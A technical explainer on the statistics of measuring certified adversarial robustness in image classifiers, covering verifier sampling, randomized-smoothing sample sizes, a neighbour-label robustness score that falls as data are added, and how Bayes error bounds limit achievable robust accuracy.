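The CC-Dist results on CIFAR-10, rounded to 70.6% attack-measured accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy, provide a realistic example. Of 10,000 images, 7,060 survive the attack. If the developer runs the verifier on 353 of these and proves 322 robust, the estimated certified accuracy is 0.706 × 322/353, or 64.4%.

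The figure of 353 comes from a plain random sample of 500 images, which would contain about 353 survivors. If the developer attacks those 500 images first, the other 147 never reach the slow part of the verifier. Both methods therefore need the same number of slow checks, and the new method adds only the attack on the other 9,500 images.

To see the benefit, split the variance of a plain sample of n images into two parts:

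c(1 − c)/n = a × q(1 − q)/n + q² × a(1 − a)/n.

The first part comes from not knowing which survivors the verifier can prove. The second comes from the varying number of survivors in the sample. With a = 0.706 and q = 0.912, the two parts are 0.057/n and 0.173/n, so three quarters of the variance comes from the attack results, which are cheap to collect. Attacking all N images replaces n by N in the second part:

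standard error = √(a × q(1 − q)/n + q² × a(1 − a)/N).

For n = 500 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the plain sample. The 95% interval runs from about 62.2% to 66.6%. A plain sample would need about 1,760 images for the same precision, of which around 1,240 would survive the attack and need the slow verifier.

The subset also tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose the verifier refutes 11 of the 353 images and leaves 20 undecided. The attack alone gives an upper bound of 70.6%. The refuted images lower the estimated bound to 0.706 × 342/353, or 68.4%.

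The gain depends on how well the attack predicts the verifier's result. For De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher, about 73% of images survive the attack, but the verifier proves robustness for only about 1.6% of the survivors. Almost all the variance is then in the first part, and the standard error stays at 0.49 points with either method. Networks like this are also the slowest to verify.

Running fast incomplete verifiers on every image can also help, because they certify the images with easy proofs. If they certified 50% of all images in the CC-Dist example, only the 20.6% that neither they nor the attack had settled would need branch-and-bound. The certified accuracy would then be 50% plus 20.6% times the share of these unsettled images that branch-and-bound proves robust. Running the same 353 branch-and-bound checks on a random sample of the unsettled images would reduce the standard error to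 about 0.7 points. Much of the remaining error comes from the limited pool of 10,000 images, which would leave a standard error of 0.48 points even if the developer verified every image.

### Two sample sizes in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify networks too large for branch-and-bound because it treats the network as a black box and certifies it statistically. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, after two earlier papers had proved looser ones. They measure radii in the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, so their radii are not comparable with the L-infinity radii of 2/255 or 0.15.

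The method turns a network into a new, smoothed classifier. To classify an image, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value, runs the network on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that the network gives the top class on a noisy copy. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, this probability may fall. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a network with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement, for which the probability becomes

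Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change while this is above one half, so it is constant within the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

At p = 90% the radius is 1.28σ, and at p = 99% it is 2.33σ.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certification algorithm estimates it. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 new ones to count how often that class appears. It uses this count to compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p, with a failure rate α of 0.001, and puts the bound into the formula for R. If the bound is not above one half, the algorithm abstains. It never refutes a point, because a low count doesn't produce an adversarial example.

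A smoothed classifier's certified accuracy therefore depends on two sample sizes. The number of noisy copies per image, n, determines how large a radius the algorithm can certify for each image, and the number of images determines the standard error of the score.

The best possible result for one image is that all n copies get the same class. The lower bound on p is then the value at which this would have a probability of α, so pⁿ = α, and the largest radius that the algorithm can ever certify is

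R_max = σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 1,000 copies, 0.001^(1/1,000) is 0.9931, so the largest radius that can be certified is 2.46σ, even for a network that gives the same answer to every input. The table shows how slowly this limit rises as the number of copies grows. Its last column gives the radius, computed from the exact value of p, that an image would need for an even chance of certification at 2σ.

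| Noisy copies per image | Largest certifiable radius | Exact radius needed for an even chance at 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | impossible |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.34σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.09σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.03σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.01σ |

Plots of certified accuracy against radius fall abruptly to zero at the largest certifiable radius. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies, for example, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.7 is zero for any network and any test set size. This zero is due to the number of copies and is not evidence that the classifier is fragile.

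Using too few copies also lowers the score at smaller radii. For example, an image with p = 98.5% has an exact radius of 2.17σ. The algorithm can certify it at 2σ only if at most 9 of 1,000 copies disagree, but on average 15 do. The image passes only about 7% of the time with 1,000 copies, and practically always with 100,000. Like a short time limit for branch-and-bound, a small number of copies makes the certified score converge to a value that is too low, and testing more images doesn't correct it.

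Ordinary predictions of the smoothed classifier have a milder version of the problem, because the classifier abstains when the counts for the two most common classes are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues certified a subsample of 500, which took about 15 hours. All 50,000 validation images would have taken 64 days. Their best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points if the subsample was random. Using ten times as many noisy copies of each image would leave that standard error unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where each image took 15 seconds, they certified all 10,000 test images in about 42 hours.

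Smoothing also adds a small risk of false certificates. With α = 0.001, on average at most one image in a thousand gets a radius that is too large. In a sample of 500, that is at most half an image, or 0.1 percentage points, which is negligible next to 2.2 points.

For a fixed number of network runs, the best split between images and copies per image depends on the radius. Fifty million runs cover 500 images with 100,000 copies each or 5,000 images with 10,000 copies each. At a certified accuracy of 49%, using 5,000 images instead of 500 cuts the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 0.7. With 10,000 copies per image, the only images lost at a radius of 2σ are those whose exact radius is close to 2σ, but no images would be certified at 3.5σ.

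Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, varies the number of copies from image to image, because many images need far fewer than 100,000 for a clear answer at a chosen radius and a few need more. The method computes a confidence sequence for p and stops sampling as soon as the interval lies entirely above or below the value needed for the radius. One version updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2ᵏ copies, so that these probabilities add up to α.

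Certifying an image at a radius of 2σ requires p to be at least 97.7%. Suppose the network gives the top class on only 60% of noisy copies. If at least five of the first 16 copies are given a different class, which happens 83% of the time, the interval already lies below 97.7% and the algorithm can stop without running the other 99,984 copies.

Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound by drawing a random number w between 0 and 1 for each image and using it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. When all n copies agree, the lower bound on p becomes (α/w)^(1/n), which is higher than α^(1/n) for w between α and 1. With 1,000 copies and w = 0.5, the certified radius rises from 2.46σ to 2.50σ. The coverage is exactly 1 − α, but the certified radius depends partly on a random number unrelated to the image, so a developer should fix the seed before testing.

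## A robustness score that falls as data are added

Adding test points brings accuracy and certified accuracy closer to fixed population scores. Zhang and Sun also tried a stricter robustness score, but on the Moons dataset it starts near 100% and falls towards zero as data are added, even for the best possible classifier.

### Whose label counts

The ordinary definition of robustness applies the test point's label to its whole perturbation set. If a test point from the upper moon lies 0.1 from a point in the lower moon, a network that labels both correctly is not robust at the test point, because its output changes within the perturbation radius of 0.15.

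Zhang and Sun's stricter definition also requires the network to give every neighbour that neighbour's own label. The two conditions contradict each other in this example, so no classifier could pass at that point. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the ordinary condition "constant in the ball" and the neighbour-label condition "exact in the ball".

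Zhang and Sun mention a third possibility: ignoring labels and checking only whether the network's answer stays the same. They reject it because a classifier that always gives the same answer would count as robust at every input. On Moons, such a classifier would have an accuracy of 50%.

### How Algorithm 1 works

An appendix to the paper sets out the calculation for Moons as Algorithm 1:

1. Draw 10,000 points to serve as centres.
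2. Draw a separate reference set of n labelled points.
3. For each centre, find its neighbours, which are the reference points within a chosen distance in the L-infinity norm.
4. Run the network on the neighbours and count how many it labels correctly.
5. Pass the centre if the number of correct neighbours equals the number of neighbours.
6. Report the share of centres that pass.

The algorithm tests only the neighbour-label condition. It doesn't use the centres' own labels or check that the network's answer is constant. A centre with no neighbours passes, because the algorithm counts zero correct neighbours out of zero as a perfect result.

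A small reference set therefore gives a very high score. Suppose 2% of the population falls within the chosen distance of a centre. With five reference points, the centre has no neighbours 90% of the time. Even a classifier that guessed at random would pass at that centre 95% of the time.

Algorithm 2 uses a single data set for both purposes, so every centre is its own neighbour. An isolated centre then passes only if the network labels it correctly, and when centres have few other neighbours, the score is close to the accuracy instead of 100%. Zhang and Sun report that the choice of algorithm made almost no difference in their experiment. This is plausible if most centres had many neighbours, because adding one more would rarely change the result.

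### Why the score falls

If each neighbour's label matches the network's answer with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a centre with k neighbours passes with probability 0.95^k. This probability falls from 60% for 10 neighbours to 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100, although the network is equally accurate in all three cases.

The number of neighbours grows with the reference set. For a centre x, let w(x) be the probability that a new reference point is both a neighbour of x and misclassified. The centre passes if none of the n reference points is of this kind, so

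P(x passes) = (1 − w(x))^n.

If 2% of the population falls near x and the network misclassifies 5% of those points, w(x) is 0.001. The centre then passes 90% of the time with 100 reference points, 37% with 1,000 and 0.005% with 10,000.

For fixed centres, the only change a new reference point can make to a result is from pass to failure, so the score can only fall or stay the same as the reference set grows. By contrast, the expected value of ordinary certified accuracy is p for any test set size, because a new test point does not change the results for the other points.

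How far the neighbour-label score falls depends on the distribution. As n grows, it approaches the share of centres with w(x) = 0. The earlier example with two evenly spread classes has such centres, because its labels are uncertain only between 0.8 and 1. With a radius of 0.15 and a classifier that switches its answer at 0.9, the expected scores are:

| Reference or test points | Neighbour-label score (Algorithm 1) | Ordinary robust accuracy |
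|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 83.0% | 75% |
| 100 | 67.0% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 65.2% | 75% |
| No limit | 65% | 75% |

The supposedly stricter score is the higher of the two when there are few reference points. As more are added, it falls and settles at 65%, because 65% of inputs lie more than 0.15 from any location where the label is uncertain. On Moons, both labels are possible at every location, so no centre has w(x) = 0 and the score approaches zero for every classifier.

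The decline is slower when match rates differ between centres. If half the centres have neighbours that match 99% of the time and the other half 91%, the average is still 95%, but 31% of centres with 50 neighbours pass, compared with 8% when every centre has a 95% match rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, gives the general rule that the average of p^k is at least the k-th power of the average p.

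Some scores for AI agents also fall as the number of trials they cover grows. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates the probability that an agent succeeds at a task k times in a row. For an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials, the estimate is 80% at k = 1 and 2.2% at k = 8. The drop causes no confusion because k is part of the score's name. The name of the neighbour-label score doesn't include n, although the score depends just as heavily on it.

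### The reported falls

Zhang and Sun give results for four data sets. Chan is another artificial data set with two coordinates, and FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Data set | Radius | Ordinary certified accuracy | Neighbour-label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 84.24% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Chan | 0.15 | 32.35% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 73.78% | 41.66% |
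| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.12% | 54.26% |

They explain that the scores fall because a larger sample puts more examples near each point, so the network is less likely to get all of them right. But they don't report n for any of the four data sets. If the image scores were still falling when the sampling stopped, 41.66% and 54.26% depend on an unknown n and can't be compared with the scores of a network tested with a different n.

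It is also unclear where the neighbours of the images came from. Both algorithms are for inputs with two coordinates. Two different photographs almost never match to within 2/255 in every colour value. With a reference set of real CIFAR-10 images, nearly every centre would therefore have no neighbours, and Algorithm 1 would give a score near 100%. Zhang and Sun say they sampled "a large finite number of neighbours". They may have drawn these from their estimate of the image distribution, but the paper does not describe how they drew or labelled them.

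The Moons figure of just below 10⁻⁷ can't come from counting passes among 10,000 centres, because the lowest possible score above zero is 1 in 10,000. If no centre passed, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 3 in 10,000. A limit of 10⁻⁷ would require about 30 million centres with no passes.

Zhang and Sun explain in the appendix why the score should approach zero. The probability of classifying every neighbour correctly is at most the product of the probabilities of each neighbour's most likely label. If one uncertain location keeps appearing in the sample, and its most likely label has probability a, the product is at most a^m after m appearances, which tends to zero. With a = 0.95, a^m drops below 10⁻⁷ after 315 appearances. The reported figure could come from a product like this, but Zhang and Sun don't say how they calculated it. A counted share would probably fall much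 more slowly, because centres far in the tails of the noise have few neighbours.

### Telling drift from noise

A single curve that falls as data are added could reflect either chance or a score whose expected value depends on the sample size. Averaging over many random subsets separates the two:

1. Choose several sizes, such as 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000.
2. At each size, draw 200 random subsets of the data and calculate the score on each one.
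3. Compare the average scores across sizes.

The average ordinary or certified accuracy over all possible subsets of a given size exactly equals the accuracy on the full test set, because every test point appears in the same share of those subsets. If 84.24% of 10,000 points pass, the average over 200 random subsets of 500 has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, so a shift of a full point between sizes would be clear evidence of drift. This check can reuse the existing results for each point, without running the verifier again.

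For Algorithm 1, the subsets must come from the reference set while the centres stay fixed. Taking subsets of the centres would leave the average unchanged and hide the drift.

The random draws aren't even necessary for Algorithm 1, because the average over all subsets has an exact formula. Let N be the size of the full reference set and B the number of misclassified neighbours of a centre. The centre passes in a subset of size m if the subset contains none of those B points, so the share of subsets in which it passes is

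C(N − B, m)/C(N, m),

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m points from N. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same ratio to calculate the chance that an AI agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. For a centre with 10 misclassified neighbours among 10,000 reference points, the share is 90.4% at m = 100, 34.9% at m = 1,000 and 0.1% at m = 5,000. Averaging over the centres gives the whole expected curve from one run of the network.

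A curve that is still falling at the largest m has not reached its limit, so a developer should report the score together with n or publish the whole curve.

### Should the definition change?

Zhang and Sun conclude that reductions this large may call for "rethinking the robustness requirement". They don't propose a replacement in that paper, but they object to treating the ordinary definition as a measure of correctness. A classifier may label an input correctly and give a neighbour the same label, even though the neighbour's true label is different. If any two inputs within the radius of each other had to share a label, all inputs in a continuous space would need the same label, because a chain of short steps can connect any two of them.

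Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the inputs are strings of bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any one bit changes the true label, so under the ordinary definition with a radius of one bit, a classifier that is right about every string has a robust accuracy of zero. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the neighbour-label definition for this reason.

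Two other papers say that a change to the input should not count as an attack if it changes the true label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that counting such changes creates an illusory trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines adversarial changes so that a classifier that always gives the true label has none at any input.

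These arguments apply when each neighbour is judged by the true label at its location. Algorithm 1 instead uses the label the neighbour happened to receive, so the arguments don't support using it on Moons. There, a point deep in the upper moon's region occasionally comes from the lower moon, and even the best possible classifier gets it wrong. Judging each neighbour by the most probable label at its location would remove this noise. The best classifier would then score 100% for every n, and a worse classifier's score would fall towards the share of centres with none of its avoidable mistakes nearby. Finding the most probable label requires knowing the distribution, which is possible for Moons but not for photographs.

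The ordinary definition needs only the label of the test point. As Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it easier to evaluate, and it still applies when inputs have no single true label. A verifier can also check the whole perturbation set, including locations where no data point will ever fall. The ordinary definition is better for reporting a test score because the score's expected value doesn't depend on the size of the test set. It is most meaningful when the radius is too small to change an input's true label. Recent work, including *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), still uses the test point's label.

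In the follow-up paper *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) keep the centre's label but no longer require every neighbour to agree with it. A point passes if the network labels it correctly and assigns a different label to at most a fraction κ of its perturbation set. They prove that the best achievable score rises with κ.

Sampling more neighbours makes this version more reliable. Suppose the network's answer differs on 5% of a correctly labelled point's perturbation set and κ is 10%, so the point should pass. The table compares two rules for judging it from a random sample of neighbours.

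| Sampled neighbours | Passes if all must agree | Passes if up to 10% may differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 98.9% |

The tolerance weakens the guarantee, however, because it limits only how often a random change alters the answer. An attacker can still search the perturbation set for the 5% of inputs that alter it.

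## How the best achievable scores are calculated

Anyone who knows the distribution of inputs and labels can calculate the best achievable scores without training a network. For a few simple distributions, the calculation needs only a table of the normal distribution. For photographs, the distribution has to be estimated, so the calculated scores depend on that estimate.

### Two Gaussian classes

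Suppose each input is a single number and two classes are equally common. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean −1.5, class B follows one with mean 1.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier answers B above zero and A below it. It gets a class B input wrong when the input falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its mean, and the same holds for class A by symmetry, so

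Bayes error = Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%,

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function.

With a radius of 0.3, the same classifier is right throughout the perturbation set only for class B inputs above 0.3 and class A inputs below −0.3. Its robust error, which is one minus its robust accuracy, is Φ(−1.2), or 11.5%.

No classifier can do better, because an attacker can move every class B input down by 0.3 and every class A input up by 0.3. The moved inputs stay within their perturbation sets, so any classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error on them. The moved classes are Gaussians with means of −1.2 and 1.2, and their Bayes error is Φ(−1.2), so the best achievable robust accuracy is 88.5%. At a radius of 1.5 or more, the attacker can make the two classes identical. Giving every input the same answer is then the best option, with a robust accuracy of 50%.

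With several coordinates, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can differ. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* gives the exact solution for classes with means μ and −μ, a shared covariance matrix Σ, and a radius r in the L2 norm. The most robust classifier answers according to the sign of w·x, with weights

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

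where τ is the number for which τ‖w‖ = r. Its robust error works out as Φ(−√(wᵀΣw)). At a radius of zero, τ is zero and w gives the most accurate classifier.

Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate has means of ±1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second, independent coordinate has means of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second coordinate separates the classes better, but an attacker with a radius of 0.25 can almost remove that separation. Solving for τ gives 0.042, which reduces the weight of the second coordinate relative to the first from 20 to 4.

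| Classifier | Error | Robust error at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.04% | 13.2% |
| Most robust | 0.6% | 6.1% |

### Estimating the Bayes error from labelled points

When the distribution is unknown, estimates usually start from a sample of inputs with one label each. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) divides the existing estimators into those based on densities, on divergences and on nearest neighbours.

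A kernel density estimate replaces each data point with a small bump, usually Gaussian, and averages the bumps within each class. The estimated densities then go into the formula for the Bayes error. This method has two biases in opposite directions. The bumps widen the classes so that they overlap more, which raises the estimate. In the Gaussian example, bumps with a standard deviation of 0.5 increase each class's standard deviation to √1.25 ≈ 1.12, and the estimate approaches 9.0% instead of 6.7% as the sample grows. Random errors in the densities lower the estimate, because the formula always uses the class with the higher estimated probability, and sometimes that class's density is too high by chance. With extremely narrow bumps, hardly any two overlap and the estimate is close to zero.

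Nearest-neighbour methods start from the error of a classifier that copies the label of the closest data point. Let η be the probability of class 1 at an input x. In a very large sample the nearest neighbour lies practically at x, so its label is a second draw with the same probabilities, and the two labels differ with probability 2η(1 − η). Averaging this over all inputs gives the limiting error R. Cover and Hart's classic result for two classes is

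Bayes error ≤ R ≤ 2 × Bayes error × (1 − Bayes error),

which can be turned around to give

(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ R.

For the two Gaussian classes, R is 9.9%, so the method puts the Bayes error between 5.2% and 9.9%. A majority vote among k neighbours narrows the range. *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) proves that for every distribution the limiting error is at most (1 + a) times the Bayes error, where a depends only on k. The value of a is 0.73 for 5 neighbours and 0.04 for 101. These guarantees apply only in the limit of infinite data. In a finite sample, the neighbours lie some distance from the point being classified, where the label probabilities may be different, and the error is usually above its limit.

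Divergence methods measure how different the two classes are without estimating either density. The generalised Henze-Penrose method links all the data points into a tree with the smallest possible total length and counts the links between points of different classes. Many such links mean the classes overlap. A formula converts the count into lower and upper bounds on the Bayes error.

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared the three approaches on artificial data with known Bayes errors. The data took four shapes, from a pair of simple clusters to nested spheres, and each scenario was simulated 2,500 times. The target was a 95% range of less than 5 percentage points for the estimation error. Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate overall but needed at least 1,000 points per class to reach the target, and 2,500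 with only four coordinates. The other methods overtook the nearest-neighbour estimates as coordinates were added, but never met the target.

A trained classifier provides a simple check, since its population error can't be lower than the Bayes error. Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *BOLT*, turn this into a training objective. For two classes with shares π₁ and π₂ and any function q(x) between 0 and 1, their bound can be written as

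Bayes error ≤ π₁ × E[q(x) | class 1] + π₂ × E[1 − q(x) | class 2].

The right-hand side is the error of a classifier that answers "class 2" with probability q(x). Training adjusts q to lower this error. The averages must be taken over points not used in training, because a network that has memorised its training points would produce a bound close to zero. On Moons, the 8.77% error after standard training is an upper bound on the Bayes error, apart from chance error in the test, and is consistent with the calculated value of 8.54%.

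### Why no estimator has a guaranteed rate

The standard error of a classifier's estimated accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for every distribution, but estimates of the Bayes error have no guaranteed rate of convergence without further conditions on the distribution. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that for any estimator and any rate, there is a distribution on which the estimator converges more slowly.

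Two distributions that look the same in a sample show why. In both, the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to ten billion, all equally likely. In the first, each number's label was fixed by a single coin toss, so the Bayes error is zero. In the second, a new coin toss decides the label each time a number appears, so the Bayes error is 50%. A sample of 10,000 points has a 99.5% chance of containing no number twice. In that case both distributions produce a list of different numbers with random labels, and no estimator can tell them apart. Any estimator must therefore be wrong by at least about 25 percentage points, on average, for one of the two distributions. A large enough sample would contain repeats, but a larger range of numbers would make them rare again.

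Training a better classifier doesn't avoid the problem. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) report in *Slow Rates of Convergence* that no classification rule approaches the Bayes error at a specified rate for all distributions.

Even an unbiased estimator of the Bayes error needs assumptions about the distribution. *An Efficient Bayes Error Rate Estimation Method* proves that a recent estimator, BN-BER, is unbiased, but no estimator that uses one label per input can be unbiased for every distribution. Suppose all n inputs are identical and each has label 1 with probability η. The average of any estimate is then a polynomial in η. The Bayes error is the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is not a polynomial because it has a corner at η = 1/2.

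### Asking several people to label each image

The two worlds in the example become easy to tell apart if each input comes with the probability of its label instead of a single label. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, built an estimator on this idea for problems with two classes. A soft label cᵢ is the probability that input i belongs to class 1, and the estimate is the average of the smaller probability:

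estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

With exact soft labels, this estimate is unbiased for every distribution. It differs from the Bayes error by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) with probability at most δ. For 10,000 images and δ = 5%, this bound is 0.68 percentage points, half of what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a pass/fail score, because each term lies between 0 and one half instead of 0 and 1. The method doesn't use the inputs, so it works equally well whether they have two coordinates or thousands.

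Exact soft labels are available for artificial data such as Moons. For real images, researchers ask many people for one label each and use each label's share of the answers as its probability. This makes the estimate of the lowest achievable error too low on average. For example, an image with two equally probable labels should contribute 50%. With one labeller, it contributes nothing because one label always has a share of zero. With three labellers it contributes 25% on average, and with 50 labellers 44.4%. The bias is much smaller for clear images. If the more probable label has a probability of 90%, three labellers give an average contribution of 9% instead of 10%.

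Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that this bias is never upward. With m labels per image, it shrinks in proportion to 1/m for clear images but only 1/√m for images near an even split. They also give a bound on the bias that can be calculated from only m and an upper limit on the Bayes error. They applied it to CIFAR-10H, which has 47 to 63 new labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With the ten classes grouped into two, the bound is 0.28 percentage points, compared with 55.7 from the earlier analysis.

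The figure of 0.28 points depends on an optimistic assumption. Ushio and colleagues set the upper limit on the Bayes error at 0.05%, the error of a Vision Transformer (a large image classifier) on the original CIFAR-10 labels. People checked those labels against a search term, while the CIFAR-10H labellers had to choose a class after seeing only the shrunken 32-by-32-pixel image. The CIFAR-10H labels vary more, and the Bayes error estimated from them is above 0.05%. If the upper limit is 1% instead, the formula allows a bias of 1.4 points.

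The change in labelling also explains how a network's error can be lower than the estimated Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in four different ways, such as animals and artefacts, and in all four the Vision Transformer's error was below the estimate. They suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, but its error was still below the estimate on newly collected images. When they scored the network against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H answers, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it. A Bayes error applies to a particular labelling process, so a network tested on labels from a different process can have a lower error.

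Ishida and colleagues also collected several labels per image for FashionMNIST, again with the classes split into two groups. They estimated a Bayes error of 3.48%, with a 95% interval of ±0.08 points. A standard network had an error of 3.85% when scored against labels drawn from the same answers.

Knowing the more probable class for each image removes the downward bias. The estimate is then the share of labels that disagree with that class, which directly measures the best classifier's error. This takes only one label per image, but anyone who knows the more probable class for every image already has the best classifier.

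Confidence scores from experts or language models can replace the many labellers, but they bias the estimate of the Bayes error upward. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the inputs with a score of 70% belong to class 1. If half the inputs certainly belong to class 1 and the other half certainly belong to class 0, a score of 50% for every input is calibrated, but it gives an estimate of 50% when the Bayes error is zero. A calibrated score averages the true probabilities over a group of inputs, and this averaging can raise the estimate but not lower it. Ushio and colleagues show that with isotonic calibration, which adjusts the scores without changing their order, the estimate converges to the true Bayes error if the original scores rank the inputs correctly.

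Ishida and colleagues used calibrated scores to estimate the lowest error rate anyone could achieve when predicting acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine learning conference, from the reviewers' ratings. Their estimates ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. The intervals of ±0.4 to ±1.0 points include the uncertainty from the limited number of papers but not this upward bias.

For more than two classes, the natural estimate is the average of one minus the largest probability. Dytso helped develop an estimator for this case, inspired by the two-class method.

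### Blurring a distribution over the perturbation set

Zhang and Sun derive a limit on robustness from the Bayes error by moving each point to a random location in its perturbation set and keeping its label. This convolves the density of each class with a uniform distribution over the perturbation set.

Blurring can't lower the Bayes error, because anyone who sees the original points can add the random movement and then match the error of the best classifier for blurred points. Zhang and Sun express this in their proof as an inequality between integrals: the largest of several blurred densities never exceeds the blurred maximum of the original densities.

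| Data set | Bayes error | Bayes error after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Moons | 8.54% | 9.24% |
| Chan | 5.39% | 9.66% |

The radius was 0.15 in both cases. Chan's error rises much more because its densities change sharply near the centre. Blurring changes the more common class there from class 0 to class 1, so even the best classifier changes its prediction.

The Bayes error after blurring limits robust accuracy. If a classifier is right throughout a point's perturbation set, it is also right at a random location in that set, so its robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on the blurred distribution. No classifier can therefore have a robust accuracy above 90.76% on Moons or 90.34% on Chan.

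These limits are loose because moving a point at random causes fewer errors than moving it where an attacker chooses. For the two Gaussian classes with a radius of 0.3, blurring raises the Bayes error from 6.7% to 7.0%, while the lowest robust error is 11.5%. Zhang and Sun state in their first theorem that optimising certified robustness means fitting the blurred distribution, but they do not account for this difference in the proof. Their robustness formula rounds down the share of the perturbation set that the classifier gets right, so any share below 100% counts as zero. The average share equals the accuracy on the blurred distribution only without this rounding.

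### Equation 27

Zhang and Sun's tighter limit adds a strip around the boundary between the classes. It is equation 27 in their paper, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Blur the distribution over the perturbation set.
2. At each location, reassign all the blurred density to its most probable class.
3. Blur the result again. The strip consists of the locations where the label is now uncertain, so it covers everything close to a change of class.
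4. Add up the density of the once-blurred distribution inside the strip, and outside it the density of all classes except the most probable one.

The total is the "irreducible" robust error. It is 14.28% for Moons, which gives the limit of 85.72%, and 32.51% for CIFAR-10, which gives 67.49%. Certified accuracies of about 65% already come close to the CIFAR-10 limit. In their follow-up paper, Zhang and Sun present this formula as the exact minimum over all classifiers.

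They also prove a simpler limit that depends only on the Bayes error and the number of classes K. The robust error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, which is 17.08% on Moons and limits robust accuracy to 82.92%. The ordinary certified accuracy of 84.24% on Moons can exceed this limit without contradiction because the limit applies to their stricter, neighbour-label definition.

### A classifier that beats the formula

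An example with two separated classes shows that equation 27 does not limit every classifier. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class 1 from 1.22 to 2.22, with equal numbers of inputs and a radius of 0.1. If a classifier switches its answer at the midpoint, 1.11, no input can reach the switch, because class 0 inputs can move up only to 1.10 and class 1 inputs down only to 1.12. The best achievable robust accuracy is therefore 100%.

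Equation 27 gives a different answer:

1. After the first blur, class 0 extends up to 1.10, and its density falls in a straight line from 1 at 0.9 to zero at 1.10. Class 1 starts at 1.12. The classes still don't overlap.
2. Only one class is possible at each location, so reassigning the density changes nothing.
3. After the second blur, class 0 extends up to 1.20 and class 1 starts at 1.02. The strip therefore runs from 1.02 to 1.20.
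4. The once-blurred density of class 0 inside the strip is a triangle from 1.02 to 1.10. Its base is 0.08 and its height is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, so its area is 0.016. Class 1 has an identical triangle. Each class makes up half the inputs, so the total is 0.5 × 0.016 + 0.5 × 0.016 = 1.6%.

The formula gives an upper limit of 98.4%, but a simple threshold scores 100%. The limit is wrong because the formula counts points that don't exist. No class 0 input lies above 1, but the first blur moves some to between 1.02 and 1.10, and the formula then requires them to withstand another movement of 0.1.

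The same problem arises with smooth distributions. For Gaussian classes and a switch at zero, equation 27 gives the probability that a class B input falls below the radius r after being moved randomly by up to r. The table compares the limit from equation 27 with the exact limit.

| Classes | Radius | Equation 27's limit | Best achievable robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, overlapping by 0.2 | 0.15 | 75% | 75% |
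| Uniform, 0.22 apart | 0.1 | 98.4% | 100% |
| Gaussian, means ±1.5 | 0.3 | 88.1% | 88.5% |
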